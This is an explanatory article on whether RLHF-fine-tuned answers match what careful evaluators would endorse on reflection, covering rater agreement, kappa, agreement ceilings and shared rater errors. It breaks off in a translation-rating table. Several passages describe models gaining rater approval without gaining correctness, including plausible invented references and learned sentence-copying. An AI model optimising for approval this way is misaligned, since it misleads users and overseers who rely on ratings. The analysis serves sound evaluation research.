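# Measuring whether fine-tuned answers match what careful evaluators would endorse on reflection

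## What it means to endorse an answer on reflection

A language model is a program that produces text by predicting which words are likely to follow a prompt. Developers first train it on large collections of text, then usually train it further to make its answers more helpful and less harmful. The dominant method for this further training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate answers and developers adjust the model to produce the kind that people rate highly. Raters often spend only minutes on an answer, but the stated aim is to produce answers that people would still approve of after checking the facts and thinking the matter over. Researchers study whether quick ratings serve that aim by comparing them with slower, better-informed ones.

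### From preference pairs to a fine-tuned model

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes the process in four steps. Human annotators compare several answers to the same prompt. If more than one annotator judged the same answers, the developers combine their verdicts, for instance by majority. They then train a reward model, a second model that scores any answer by predicting how humans would rate it. Finally, they use those scores to fine-tune the language model, adjusting its parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

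The usual unit of data is the preference pair: two answers to one prompt, of which a rater marks the better. In a common formulation, if the reward model gives answer A the score r(A) and answer B the score r(B), the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is

1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

When two answers have equal scores, the reward model predicts a 50 percent chance that a rater will prefer each one. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to about 73 percent, and a lead of three points raises it to about 95 percent. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. The formula doesn't account for whether an answer is true, so if raters prefer a fluent wrong answer to a clumsy right one in 73 of 100 such pairs, an accurate reward model will score the wrong answer about one point higher.

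Lambert points out in *Preference Data* that even when a rater chooses well, the chosen answer is only better than the alternative shown, and both may be wrong. Some early projects let raters score the strength of their preference on an eight-point scale, then reduced each score to a choice between two answers. Lambert also warns that raters' biases, such as favoring long or flattering answers, pass easily into the finished model. Some newer methods train directly on the preference pairs without a reward model, but those pairs come from the same kind of rater.

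### Approval, judgement and correctness

Immediate approval is the rating a person gives an answer at first look, usually within minutes and without outside checking. A considered judgement is the verdict a person reaches with enough time, information and expertise to examine the answer properly. An answer is correct if it is true, whatever anyone thinks of it.

The answer a person approves of at once, the answer they endorse on reflection and the correct answer can all be different. In an invented example, a man finds a damp patch on his bedroom wall and asks a chatbot for the cause. It gives three possible answers: condensation, a faulty gutter and a leaking heating pipe. He immediately approves of the condensation answer, which is clear, friendly and easy to act on, since it tells him to open the windows. That evening he finds a cracked gutter above the patch, reads about damp for an hour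 and talks to a neighbour who is a builder. They both settle on the gutter answer. In spring, a plumber opens the wall and finds a pinhole leak in a heating pipe, the cause given in the answer the man had barely read.

Reflective endorsement is approval that survives proper examination. It is the target, and considered judgements are estimates of it. The man would have dropped the gutter theory if he had seen the wall opened, so his verdict that evening was a considered judgement but not one he would have endorsed on reflection. On questions of fact, reflective endorsement and correctness should converge as the examination improves. On other questions, such as whether a letter of condolence strikes the right tone, there may be no correct answer apart from what suitable judges would endorse.

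### Where the target comes from

The idea that some judgements deserve more trust because of how people reach them has a well-known source in moral philosophy. In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, Rawls (1951) asked whether a reasonable method exists for settling conflicts of interest, and proposed to start from the judgements most likely to be sound. He first described competent judges as people of at least normal intelligence who know the facts of the case, will reconsider an opinion when they meet new evidence, try to allow for their own prejudices, and can imagine what the interests at stake mean to the people who have them. He did not define these judges by their verdicts, because he wanted to count their verdicts in favour of a principle, and he could not do that if accepting the principle was what made them competent. A rating study is circular in the same way if researchers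 choose its careful raters for their agreement with the quick ratings the study is supposed to test.

Rawls then set seven conditions on the judgement itself. The judge must be safe from the foreseeable consequences of the verdict, and must not stand to gain from it. The case must be a real conflict of interests, preferably an ordinary one and not especially difficult. The verdict must follow a careful inquiry into the facts, in which everyone concerned has a fair chance to state their side. The judge must feel certain of the verdict. The verdict must be stable, meaning that competent judges reach the same one on similar cases at other times and places; if a third of them decide one way, a third the other way and the rest cannot decide, none of their verdicts counts as considered. The judge must not have derived the verdict by consciously applying an ethical principle, because the verdict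 could not then be used to test that principle.

Inquiry into the facts, hearing the other side and stability clearly carry over to rating a language model's answers. Rawls's preference for easy cases does not, because quick and careful verdicts are most likely to differ on difficult answers, and developers most need to know about those.

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971, revised 1999), Rawls kept the general approach of the earlier paper but gave shorter conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* summarises them as requiring that the person judging have the ability, the opportunity and the desire to decide rightly. Someone who is badly informed, frightened or in line to profit does not meet them. People start from their considered judgements, then adjust their judgements and general principles to one another, in the light of the relevant arguments, until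 the two agree. Rawls called this state reflective equilibrium and doubted that anyone could fully reach it. *Reflective Equilibrium* also warns that a person can meet all the conditions, feel confident and still be grossly mistaken, which matters for measurement.

Philosophers disagree about whether to keep the entry conditions. In *Reflective Equilibrium is Enough*, Rechnitzer and Schmidt argue that the method is stronger without them, admitting doubtful judgements and assessing them through the process of adjustment. That argument has less force for a rating study, which usually has no later stage to correct a bad verdict.

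*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) addresses a related problem in machine learning. People can show a system how to do some tasks and can judge the results of others they could not do themselves, but some answers have flaws too subtle for them to notice. The paper proposes training two AI systems to argue against each other before a human judge, on the hypothesis that lying is harder than refuting a lie. In its example, the question is where to go on holiday. One system proposes Alaska and the other Bali, and the judge leans towards Bali because it sounds warmer. The first system objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time. The second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks, and the judge favours Bali again. The judge might have felt ready to decide at any of these points, so the debate ends when the losing side no longer expects any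 further statement to change the judge's mind, rather than when the judge feels sure. This rule is a fairly exact test of whether approval has survived examination.

Irving and colleagues also worried that judges might believe whatever they wanted to hear, since people tend to rate an argument by whether they already accept its conclusion. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) surveys the experiments that followed. One found that debate did not make judges more accurate, but later ones found that it did, and that accuracy rose as the debaters became stronger.

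Irving and Askell (2019) state the target most directly in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*. By human values they mean roughly whatever causes people to choose one option over another, "suitably corrected by reflection". They imagine a person with access to all the world's knowledge, unlimited time to think and help in avoiding biases, and suggest that this person's answer could define what an AI system ought to do. Ordinary answers fall short of this because people judge by fast rules of thumb, lack specialist knowledge or cannot work through the problem in the time they have. Training on those answers can produce a system whose output sounds plausible but is wrong in ways that are not obvious.

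Irving and Askell acknowledge that reflective equilibrium may not be well defined for real people, and they expect some disagreement to persist even if people reached it. One of their trials also shows that more information does not guarantee a better verdict. In an informal debate about theoretical computer science, a lay judge followed the whole exchange and still picked the debater who was lying. The judge had misunderstood the question, and the honest debater never realised it.

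### What a rating is supposed to measure

A researcher who says that a careful verdict is better than a quick one needs some view of what the verdict is for. Coyne distinguishes three such views, which he calls extension, evidence and authority.

On the extension view, annotators stand in for the designers, who do not have time to judge every answer themselves. A measurement is correct if it matches what the designers would have said. The natural check is to compare the annotators' labels with gold answers, which are labels set by a more careful procedure and withheld from the raters being tested. Coyne places OpenAI's InstructGPT project under this view. Its researchers, Ouyang and colleagues (2022), wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they tended to reject annotators who agreed with them less than 75 percent of the time.

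On the evidence view, annotators know something that the designers do not. They may know a fact, such as whether a dose of medication is right. A correct measurement then matches the fact, annotators with relevant expertise deserve more weight, and agreement among annotators is a reason for some confidence. Annotators may instead supply evidence about a community, such as whether its members find a joke offensive. A correct measurement then reproduces the spread of opinion. If 40 percent of the community takes offence, the right result is 40 percent, and a unanimous panel would suggest a problem with the sample.

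Annotators who form a random or representative sample of the public may instead have authority, meaning some right to settle a question, much as a legislature does. There need not be an independent standard for their verdict to match, and the measurement is correct if the selection and counting were fair. Disagreement among the annotators is then not evidence of error, and testing them against the designers' gold answers would defeat the purpose of letting them decide.

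Reflective endorsement fits the evidence view best, because on that view a careful verdict is evidence of what people would approve of after fuller examination. It can also fit the extension view if the designers want to follow their users' reflective opinions. Coyne allows for nested preferences of this kind. It fits the authority view least well, because an expert panel has no standing to overrule a representative one, although the organisers could give the representative panel more time and information before it votes.

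Annotators are rarely told which of these jobs they have. Coyne cites an InstructGPT instruction to ensure that outputs are "helpful, truthful, and harmless", which leaves open whether annotators should apply company policy, their own opinion or the community's. He suspects that such vagueness partly explains the low agreement that many projects report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, question whether a rating reflects any preference at all, because people readily answer survey questions on which they have no opinion. Their signs of a genuine preference are answers that stay the same over time and across equivalent wordings, fit the person's related attitudes and predict what the person does.

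### Stand-ins for a verdict nobody can observe

Researchers cannot observe reflective endorsement directly, because nobody has unlimited time and knowledge. They have to use substitutes, and each one relies on an assumption.

- Asking experts assumes that their training bears on the question and that they do not all share the same misconception.
- Giving raters more time assumes that their mistakes come from haste and not from facts they have no means of finding.
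- Letting raters discuss an answer assumes that good arguments change minds more often than confident or senior colleagues do.
- Testing raters against withheld answers assumes that those answers are right and that questions with known answers resemble the ones without.
- Asking the same person again assumes that a steady opinion is a sound one.
- Asking after the outcome assumes that the answer caused the outcome and that luck and hindsight do not colour the verdict.

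Consistency alone is a weak guarantee. As Ghafouri and colleagues note, a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will be consistent but will measure something other than what the study intended. Withheld answers can test the other substitutes. Irving and Askell hope to identify good judges by comparing them with other judges, with experts or with people who have had more time. They add that an experimenter needs an independent source of truth to tell whether any such filter works.

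### The before-and-after measurement

Comparing quick and careful ratings of one model's answers shows how far the two differ. Measuring the effect of fine-tuning takes four sets of ratings, because researchers need both quick and careful ratings from before and after fine-tuning. They collect an answer from each version of the model to every prompt on a fixed list. One group of raters judges all the answers quickly and another judges them carefully, and neither group knows which version wrote which answer. The researchers then compare the change in quick approval with the change in careful endorsement.

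Here is the calculation for 100 prompts, with one answer to each from either version. All the figures are invented.

| Verdicts on 100 invented answers | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Quick yes, careful yes | 45 | 48 |
| Quick yes, careful no | 15 | 22 |
| Quick no, careful yes | 5 | 3 |
| Quick no, careful no | 35 | 27 |
| Total quick approval | 60 | 70 |
| Total careful endorsement | 50 | 51 |

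After fine-tuning, quick raters approve 10 more answers and careful raters endorse 1 more. A developer who saw only the quick ratings would report a clear improvement. Of the answers that quick raters approved, careful raters rejected 15 out of 60 (25 percent) before fine-tuning and 22 out of 70 (31 percent) afterwards. Researchers have found real fine-tuned models whose approval rose without a matching rise in correctness.

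The gap between 10 and 1 has other possible explanations. The careful raters may have checked only accuracy while the fine-tuning improved the tone, in which case the two groups were judging different qualities. Chance may also contribute to the gap. Suppose the careful verdict improved on 11 prompts and worsened on 10. The net gain of 1 then has a standard error, the typical size of a chance fluctuation, of about 4.6 points, so the true change could easily be a loss. With 1,000 prompts and the same proportions, the standard error would fall to about 1.5 points.

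The same table yields the two usual measures of how well raters match. The agreement rate is the share of items on which two raters give the same label. If the quick and the careful verdicts count as two raters, they agree on 45 + 35 = 80 answers before fine-tuning and on 48 + 27 = 75 afterwards. Some of that agreement would arise by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement rate, p(o), with the rate that chance alone would give, p(e):

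κ = (p(o) − p(e)) / (1 − p(e)).

A kappa of 0 means agreement is at the level expected by chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Before fine-tuning, if one rater said yes at random to 60 percent of the answers and the other to 50 percent, they would agree on 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 50 percent of them. The observed agreement is 80 percent, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60. After fine-tuning, the chance rate is 50.4 percent and kappa falls to about 0.50.

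Correcting for chance agreement matters most when one label dominates. Two raters who each approve 90 percent of answers at random will agree on about 82 percent of them, but their kappa will be about 0. Raters of language model answers often agree on roughly 60 to 80 percent of items, which is hard to interpret without knowing how common each label was. Neither percent agreement nor kappa shows whether the raters are right, since two raters who made exactly the same mistakes would have a kappa of 1.

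## Raters of summaries, and what 60 to 80 percent agreement implies

Anyone who can follow a short post can judge a summary of it without expert knowledge or outside checking, but trained raters still disagree about which of two summaries is better in roughly a quarter to a third of cases. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) reports how a group of raters learned this task and how often they agreed with each other and with the researchers who trained them. The project's language models are long out of date, but its figures are detailed enough to work out what an agreement rate implies.

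### How the raters learned the task

The project used about 123,000 Reddit posts whose writers had added a short summary. Hired raters, whom the paper calls labelers, read a post and chose the better of two summaries. Researchers at OpenAI trained a reward model on nearly 65,000 of these choices and used it to fine-tune a language model. They wanted summaries that were good by their own judgement, meaning that a summary should convey the post faithfully to someone who will never read it. This is Coyne's extension view, because the labelers stood in for the researchers, whose own choices served as gold answers.

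The researchers first compared many summaries themselves. They discussed disagreements with a few early labelers, then wrote instructions for a larger group. New labelers went through paid training on a shared set of comparisons, and for some of these they learned immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept the labelers who worked fast enough and agreed with them often enough. Later, 10 to 20 percent of each labeler's questions came from a common pool, so the researchers could track agreement and show labelers where they had differed from others. The researchers paid labelers by the hour rather than by the comparison, answered their questions in a chat room and held occasional video calls about difficult cases.

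Before seeing the post, each labeler also wrote down what they took each summary to mean. Stiennon and colleagues call these notes "naive interpretations". Suppose a summary reads "She found out and now I can't go back". Someone who has just read the post fills in that "she" is the landlady without noticing the gap, while someone who hasn't read it has to guess, as the summary's eventual reader would. The labelers then read the post, compared the summaries and marked on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one was better. The researchers found that the notes exposed ambiguities, but didn't report agreement rates with and without the notes.

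### How often raters agreed

When comparing summaries written by one of the smaller models, labelers agreed with researchers 77 percent of the time (standard error 2 points), and researchers agreed with each other 73 percent of the time (standard error 4 points). Both figures exclude comparisons on which either person was indifferent, so agreement over all comparisons would probably be lower.

How often researchers agreed with each other depended heavily on which summaries they were comparing. They agreed about 65 percent of the time when both summaries came from the same fine-tuned model, which was the hardest comparison, and about 80 percent when one came from a model and the other from the post's author, which was the easiest. On comparisons they had discussed, they agreed about 95 percent of the time. That last figure is hard to interpret because discussion can raise agreement either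 by helping people notice what they missed or by leading them to defer to whoever spoke first.

In the reward model's training data, two labelers agreed 72 percent of the time. The researchers usually collected one label per comparison so they could cover more comparisons, but they collected several for some. On those, a single labeler agreed with the researchers 72 percent of the time, and the majority of three labelers agreed with them 77 percent.

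An earlier OpenAI project had much less success. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, asked labelers to pick the best of four summaries of a Reddit post, so two people choosing at random would agree 25 percent of the time. Two authors of the paper agreed 61 percent of the time, two labelers 46 percent, and an author and a labeler only 38 percent. (The main text gives 46 percent as the rate between authors and labelers, but the fuller breakdown in the appendix assigns it to pairs of labelers.)

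*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) covers a wider range of tasks. Raters for OpenAI's InstructGPT ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, and most of the prompts came from customers. The raters who supplied the training data agreed with each other 72.6 percent of the time. A separate group, who supplied no training data and had not taken the screening test, agreed 77.3 percent of the time, so screening evidently did not guarantee higher agreement.

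Raters had more freedom in Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022). Crowdworkers held open-ended conversations with a model and, at each turn, chose the more helpful and honest of two replies, or the more harmful one when they were trying to provoke bad behaviour. They mostly decided for themselves what "helpful", "honest" and "harmful" meant. Anthropic did not select workers for agreement, and its researchers agreed with them about 63 percent of the time on average, which the paper calls poor.

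The last column gives Cohen's kappa, calculated by assuming that raters choose each option equally often. It corrects for chance agreement, which makes the four-option and two-option figures easier to compare.

| Raters | Options | Agreement rate | Approximate kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues: two authors | 4 | 61% | 0.48 |
| Ziegler and colleagues: two labelers | 4 | 46% | 0.28 |
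| Ziegler and colleagues: author and labeler | 4 | 38% | 0.17 |
| Stiennon and colleagues: two researchers | 2 | 73% | 0.46 |
| Stiennon and colleagues: researcher and labeler | 2 | 77% | 0.54 |
| Stiennon and colleagues: two labelers, training data | 2 | 72% | 0.44 |
| Ouyang and colleagues: two training labelers | 2 | 72.6% | 0.45 |
| Ouyang and colleagues: two held-out labelers | 2 | 77.3% | 0.55 |
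| Bai and colleagues: researcher and crowdworker | 2 | 63% | 0.26 |

After correcting for chance, the researchers agreed with each other about equally in the two summary projects (0.48 and 0.46). The large difference between the projects was in how well the labelers matched the researchers.

### From an agreement rate to an agreement ceiling

When raters agree with each other 73 percent of the time, the agreement ceiling, the highest rate at which any predictor could match the label of a randomly chosen rater, is usually above 73 percent. A model may therefore predict raters' labels better than the raters predict each other's.

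Suppose that every preference pair has one better answer, and that each rater finds it with probability p, independently of the others. Two raters agree if both are right or both are wrong:

A = p² + (1 − p)².

Solving for p, and assuming that raters are right more often than not, gives

p = (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2.

Raters who agree 60 percent of the time are then each right 72 percent of the time. Agreement of 73 percent corresponds to 84 percent accuracy, and agreement of 80 percent to 89 percent accuracy. Agreement is lower than accuracy because an error by either rater can cause a disagreement. A predictor that always picked the better answer would match a randomly chosen rater with probability p, the rater's accuracy, so p is the highest agreement with raters that a predictor can expect.

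If two people have different accuracies, p and q, their agreement rate is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). Anthropic's 63 percent agreement would imply an accuracy of about 75 percent if researchers and crowdworkers were equally good. If the researchers were right 85 percent of the time, the crowdworkers would be right only 69 percent of the time.

Suppose instead that raters split evenly on a share c of the pairs and are unanimous on the rest. Two raters agree on all the unanimous pairs and half the others, so A = 1 − c/2. The best predictor matches a rater equally often, so the ceiling is also A. An agreement rate of 73 percent would then mean that raters split evenly on 54 percent of the pairs and that no predictor could exceed 73 percent.

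These two cases are the extremes. For any set of preference pairs and a large pool of raters, let m(i) be the share of raters who choose the more popular answer in pair i, so m(i) is at least ½. A predictor that doesn't know which rater it will face does best by choosing the more popular answer, which is correct with probability m(i). The ceiling C is the average of m(i) over all pairs. Two random raters agree on pair i with probability m(i)² + (1 − m(i))², and A is the average of this probability over all pairs.

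The ceiling is at least A. Since 1 − m(i) is no larger than m(i),

m(i)² + (1 − m(i))² ≤ m(i)² + m(i)(1 − m(i)) = m(i).

This holds for every pair, so it holds for the averages, and A ≤ C.

The ceiling is also at most (1 + √(2A − 1))/2. The function f(m) = m² + (1 − m)² is convex (its graph curves upwards), so its average is never less than its value at the average m. Therefore A ≥ C² + (1 − C)², and solving for C gives the limit.

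For example, if the majority shares on four pairs are 100, 90, 70 and 50 percent, the ceiling is their average, 77.5 percent. The agreement rates on the same pairs are 100, 82, 58 and 50 percent, which average 72.5 percent. A researcher who knew only the average agreement rate could place the ceiling between 72.5 and 83.5 percent.

When labels are balanced, chance agreement is one half, so kappa is (A − ½)/(1 − ½) = 2A − 1, where A is the observed agreement rate. Labels are usually close to balanced when developers shuffle which answer appears on the left.

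| Agreement rate | Kappa, balanced labels | Range for the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.20 | 60–72% |
| 70% | 0.40 | 70–82% |
| 73% | 0.46 | 73–84% |
| 80% | 0.60 | 80–89% |

The rate at which raters agree with each other is a lower bound on the ceiling for a reward model's accuracy in predicting their choices. This matters when a developer decides whether a reward model has learned all it can. The InstructGPT reward models of Ouyang and colleagues predicted the choices of labelers in their training set 72.4 percent of the time, almost exactly the rate at which those labelers agreed with each other. The ceiling could be as high as 84 percent, so the models may have had more to learn. Their accuracy fell to 69.6 percent on groups of labelers whose choices they had not trained on.

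### Locating the ceiling with extra votes

The range in the table is about 10 points wide, and extra labels can narrow it. Apart from sampling error, the ceiling must be at least as high as the rate at which the group vote of several labelers predicts another labeler's choice. Stiennon and colleagues measured this rate on four sets of summaries. Standard errors are in brackets, and the last column is calculated from the agreement rate between two labelers.

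| Summaries compared | Two labelers | Labeler and group vote | Labeler and largest reward model in the comparison | Upper limit on ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit, smaller model before human feedback | 68.6% (1.7) | 74.4% (2.0) | 70.8% (1.8) | 80% |
| Reddit, larger model before human feedback | 70.8% (2.6) | 73.1% (2.9) | 69.7% (1.1) | 82% |
| Reddit, larger model after human feedback | 60.4% (5.9) | 66.0% (7.6) | 62.3% (2.1) | 73% |
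| News articles, larger model trained on news summaries | 66.9% (4.3) | 74.5% (6.8) | 66.5% (1.3) | 79% |

The group vote did better than a single labeler in every row, by 2 to 8 points, but only the gap in the first row is large compared with its standard errors. The reward model predicted about as well as one labeler but usually worse than the group. Agreement was lowest on summaries by the model fine-tuned on human feedback. That estimate is rough, but it fits the researchers' own 65 percent agreement on similar comparisons. If fine-tuning leaves fewer obviously bad answers to choose between, later ratings will be noisier than earlier ones, and a before-and-after study will need more ratings.

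The rise from 72 to 77 percent when three labelers voted gives another way to locate the ceiling. Assume that labelers and researchers are equally accurate. If all errors are independent and equally likely on every comparison, 72 percent agreement implies that each person is right 83 percent of the time. The majority of three is right with probability

M = p³ + 3p²(1 − p),

which comes to 92 percent. That majority would match a researcher with probability Mp + (1 − M)(1 − p), or 78 percent. In the coin-flip model, voting does not help. The three labelers already agree on the clear comparisons, and their majority on a coin flip is still a coin flip, so agreement with the researchers stays at 72 percent.

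The observed 77 percent is much closer to the first prediction. A mixture fits both figures. If 20 percent of comparisons are coin flips and people are right on 87 percent of the rest, single labelers match researchers 72 percent of the time and majorities of three match them 77 percent of the time. The ceiling under this mixture is 0.5 × 20 + 0.87 × 80, or about 80 percent.

But the fit depends heavily on the 77 percent figure, for which the researchers gave no standard error. Their neighbouring estimates have standard errors of two to four points. If the true figure were 75 percent, the same calculation would put the share of coin flips at about 40 percent and the ceiling at 76 percent. If it were 79 percent, no mixture of this kind would fit, since the prediction is 78 percent even with no coin flips. The exercise supports the modest conclusion that much of the disagreement was error that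 voting could remove.

### Errors that raters share

All these calculations assume that the majority answer is more likely to be right than wrong. The agreement rate cannot confirm this, because the equation A = p² + (1 − p)² has two solutions for p, one above a half and one below. For example, raters who are right 10 percent of the time agree with each other as often as raters who are right 90 percent of the time.

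Suppose one answer in each pair contains an invented but plausible reference, and 90 percent of raters prefer that answer because it looks well sourced. Two raters will agree 82 percent of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), and with balanced labels their kappa will be 0.64, higher than any figure from the projects above. But 90 percent of their labels will be wrong, and taking the majority vote of three raters raises that to 97 percent.

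Filtering for agreement has a similar problem. Suppose that on 900 of 1,000 preference pairs, each rater has a 75 percent chance of choosing the better answer, and on the other 100 the plausible reference fools 90 percent of raters. With one rater per pair, about 315 labels are wrong, 90 of them because of the reference. If the developer instead collects three labels per pair and keeps only the pairs on which all three agree, about 394 of the ordinary pairs remain, 14 of them mislabeled, along with 73 of the pairs with the reference, nearly all mislabeled. The overall error rate falls from 32 to 19 percent, but the reference now accounts for 84 percent of the errors, up from 29 percent. The filtered labels therefore train the reward model more consistently to reward the reference.

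Ziegler and colleagues may have found a real example. Their labelers preferred the fine-tuned model's summaries to the human-written ones for 96 percent of Reddit posts, and preferred the post's first few sentences, simply copied out, to the human-written ones for 97 percent. The fine-tuned model had also learned to copy, reproducing whole sentences 71 percent of the time. The researchers had told labelers to penalise inaccuracy but had not mentioned copying, and a copied sentence is nearly always accurate. They suspected that some labelers were mainly checking for copied text, which is quick, rather than judging the summary's quality.

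The labelers' preference had some merit. When the authors checked 30 of the fine-tuned model's Reddit summaries, they found 26 accurate, compared with 8 of 30 from a model trained only to imitate human-written summaries. But the authors had wanted more than accuracy. Quality control may have made the problem worse. Scale AI, the company that supplied the labelers, built test questions from comparisons on which several trusted labelers agreed, and dropped freelancers who did badly on them. If the trusted labelers used the shortcut, this procedure would have favoured others who used it too.

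A shared error can show up when a second group, judging by a different procedure, labels the same items. For one preference pair, let a share x of the labelers and a share y of the researchers choose the answer on the left. Two labelers agree with probability x² + (1 − x)², two researchers with probability y² + (1 − y)², and one of each with probability xy + (1 − x)(1 − y). Subtracting the last of these from the average of the other two leaves

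(x − y)².

Agreement between quick and careful raters can fall short of the average agreement within each group. This shortfall is zero if the two groups have the same spread of opinion, however much each disagrees within itself, and it grows as their typical opinions move apart. If two quick raters agree 75 percent of the time, two careful raters do too, and a quick and a careful rater agree 65 percent of the time, the shortfall is 0.10. The groups' vote shares then typically differ by the square root of 0.10, or about 32 percentage points. A low rate of agreement between quick and careful raters means little without this comparison.

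The same reasoning works with four options, where the shortfall is half the sum of the squared differences. In Ziegler and colleagues' data on summaries, agreement within the two groups averages (46 + 61)/2 = 53.5 percent, but an author and a labeler agreed only 38 percent of the time. The shortfall of 15.5 points has a standard error of roughly 6, so it is unlikely to be chance, which suggests that the labelers judged summaries by a different standard from the authors. When the same project asked people to choose the most positive continuation of a story, agreement averaged 50 percent within groups and was 44 percent between them, a gap that chance could easily explain.

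Stiennon and colleagues knew about this mismatch and designed their closer training to fix it, which seems to have worked. Their labelers agreed with researchers 77 percent of the time, at least as often as members of either group agreed with each other. (On the same comparisons, agreement between the groups should not exceed the average agreement within them, so the excess is probably due to chance or to a different mix of comparisons.) Their labelers also gave low marks to sentences copied from the start of a Reddit post, which the earlier labelers had strongly preferred. The two projects used different selections of posts, but a reversal that large suggests the earlier consensus depended on how the labelers had learned the task.

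The result was different for news articles, where the trained labelers also preferred the first three sentences to the published summary, rating them 6.2 out of 7 on average against 5.5. The researchers took this as a warning and went through 143 of the comparisons. In 20 of them, labelers had rated the opening sentences at least three points higher, so the researchers read the labelers' explanations. Of those 20 published summaries, 13 left out a key point and 10 added information that was not in the article. The researchers concluded that the labelers had been reasonable and the published summaries were poor, which they could not have learned from the agreement rate without reading the explanations.

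This kind of check cannot catch an error that researchers and labelers both make. A bias toward longer summaries may be one such error. In one test, people made small edits to improve existing summaries, and other people chose between the original and edited versions without knowing which was which. They chose the edited version 89 percent of the time when it was longer than the original and 76 percent of the time when it was shorter. The edits that added length may have been better, or most people may overvalue length. Stiennon and colleagues estimated that length accounted for about 5 points of their best model's lead over the human-written summaries. After that correction, labelers still preferred the model's summaries about 65 percent of the time.

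They also tried removing labels in which the labeler had less confidence, which made the reward model less accurate, and labels from workers who agreed less with others, which did not help. This is not surprising, because noisy labels still carry information. But they measured the reward model's accuracy against labels from the same workforce, so the test would not have revealed a flaw that most of those workers shared.

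### When both answers are acceptable

People can also disagree without anyone being wrong. Stiennon and colleagues give an example in which seven labelers split four to three. The post's writer dreads shopping for a wedding dress because her mother left when she was 14, and is also having trouble with her bridal party. One summary covers both worries but says she has doubts about trying on dresses, which she never quite says. The other is accurate but reports only her fear of breaking down in front of her future mother-in-law. A labeler who cares most about coverage will choose the first, one who cares most about accuracy will choose the second, and each might stand by that choice after an hour's thought.

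Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *Hidden Consensus* that RLHF discards this kind of disagreement. Their opening example is the date of Malaysia's independence. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, and Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore formed Malaysia in 1963. Both dates are defensible, but a training procedure that keeps only the most popular answer will teach a model only one of them.

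Their study asked 20 Malaysians to judge answers to 107 prompts about matters such as religion, language and work. Three participants saw each prompt with three answers from different language models. They marked each answer as acceptable or not, gave a reason, and could accept all three or none. On 85 of the prompts, or 79 percent, at least two answers were each accepted by two or more participants. Individual participants accepted more than one answer 70 percent of the time.

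The counts in the paper are not enough to calculate an exact agreement rate, but they show that two participants gave the same verdict on an answer between 58 and 68 percent of the time. Participants accepted 65 percent of all answers, so chance alone would produce about 54 percent agreement. Kappa is therefore somewhere between 0.1 and 0.3, which means that participants agreed about which answers were acceptable only a little more often than they would have by chance.

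This weakens the main result. If each participant had accepted answers at random, with a 65 percent chance each time, a given answer would win at least two of three votes 72 percent of the time, and at least two of the three answers would do so on about 80 percent of prompts. The observed 79 percent is about what random acceptance would produce. Chua and colleagues found no sign that participants who accepted more answers also strayed further from the majority (a correlation of −0.09), but with 20 people, that test could have missed a fairly strong relationship. The participants' written reasons are better evidence. For example, three participants accepted practical advice about using Malay in a private company, and two of them also accepted an answer about the tension between national language and office custom, because it explained something the advice did not.

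People who accept two answers may still prefer one of them. For example, a person may find both dates acceptable but think 1963 is the better reply to a question about Malaysia. The study shows that people will accept several answers when the form allows it, while in RLHF raters usually have to choose the better of two. A rater who finds both equally good may pick at random, and that choice will look like noise in the data. Some of the random choices in the summary project could have come from raters who found both summaries equally good.

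Noise and real differences of opinion can produce the same agreement rate, but collecting more data affects them differently. A larger panel will settle on the better answer if raters make independent mistakes. But if 60 percent of people firmly prefer one acceptable answer and 40 percent the other, a larger panel will only measure the split more precisely, and the majority's answer will be no more correct. The ceiling on how many labels a predictor can match also assumes that it does not know which rater it will face. If half of all raters always answer 1957 and the other half always answer 1963, that predictor can match only 50 percent of labels, but one that knows each person's earlier answers could match them all. Knowing who the rater is would not help to predict random slips. Researchers can also ask the same person the same question again, since a firm opinion should usually stay the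 same, while a random choice between two answers will change half the time.

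## Translations and retinal scans judged again with more care

Judging the same items again with more care can show where a majority of raters is probably wrong. Researchers in machine translation and ophthalmology collected such second judgments before chatbots were widely used. The systems they tested are obsolete, but their study designs are still useful. Their more careful procedures added some mix of time, context, expertise and discussion, and it matters which of these changed the judgments.

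### Professional translators and the crowd

The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) holds a yearly competition and ranks the entries by human ratings. In 2020, its raters scored segments of one or more sentences from 0 to 100. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) collected new ratings for ten sets of translations from English into German and ten from Chinese into English. People had produced five of the sets, and machines the rest. One of the German sets was a paraphrase, in which linguists had reworded an existing translation as freely as they could.

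Crowd workers rated the segments from 0 to 6, and six professional translators in each language pair used the same scale. Six other professionals used a method called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), in which they marked every error they found, up to five per segment, and labelled its type and severity. The penalty was usually 1 point for a minor error, 5 for a major one, and 25 for a segment too garbled to analyse. All the raters, including the original WMT raters, could see the surrounding document, so document context does not explain why their verdicts differed.

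The table gives the ranks of selected translations. Each language pair had ten translations, but WMT had no score for the first human translation from Chinese, so it ranked only nine for that pair.

| Translation | WMT raters | Crowd, 0–6 scale | Professionals, 0–6 scale | Professionals marking errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German, first human | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| German, second human | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
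| German, human paraphrase | 10 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| German, best machine by error marks | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
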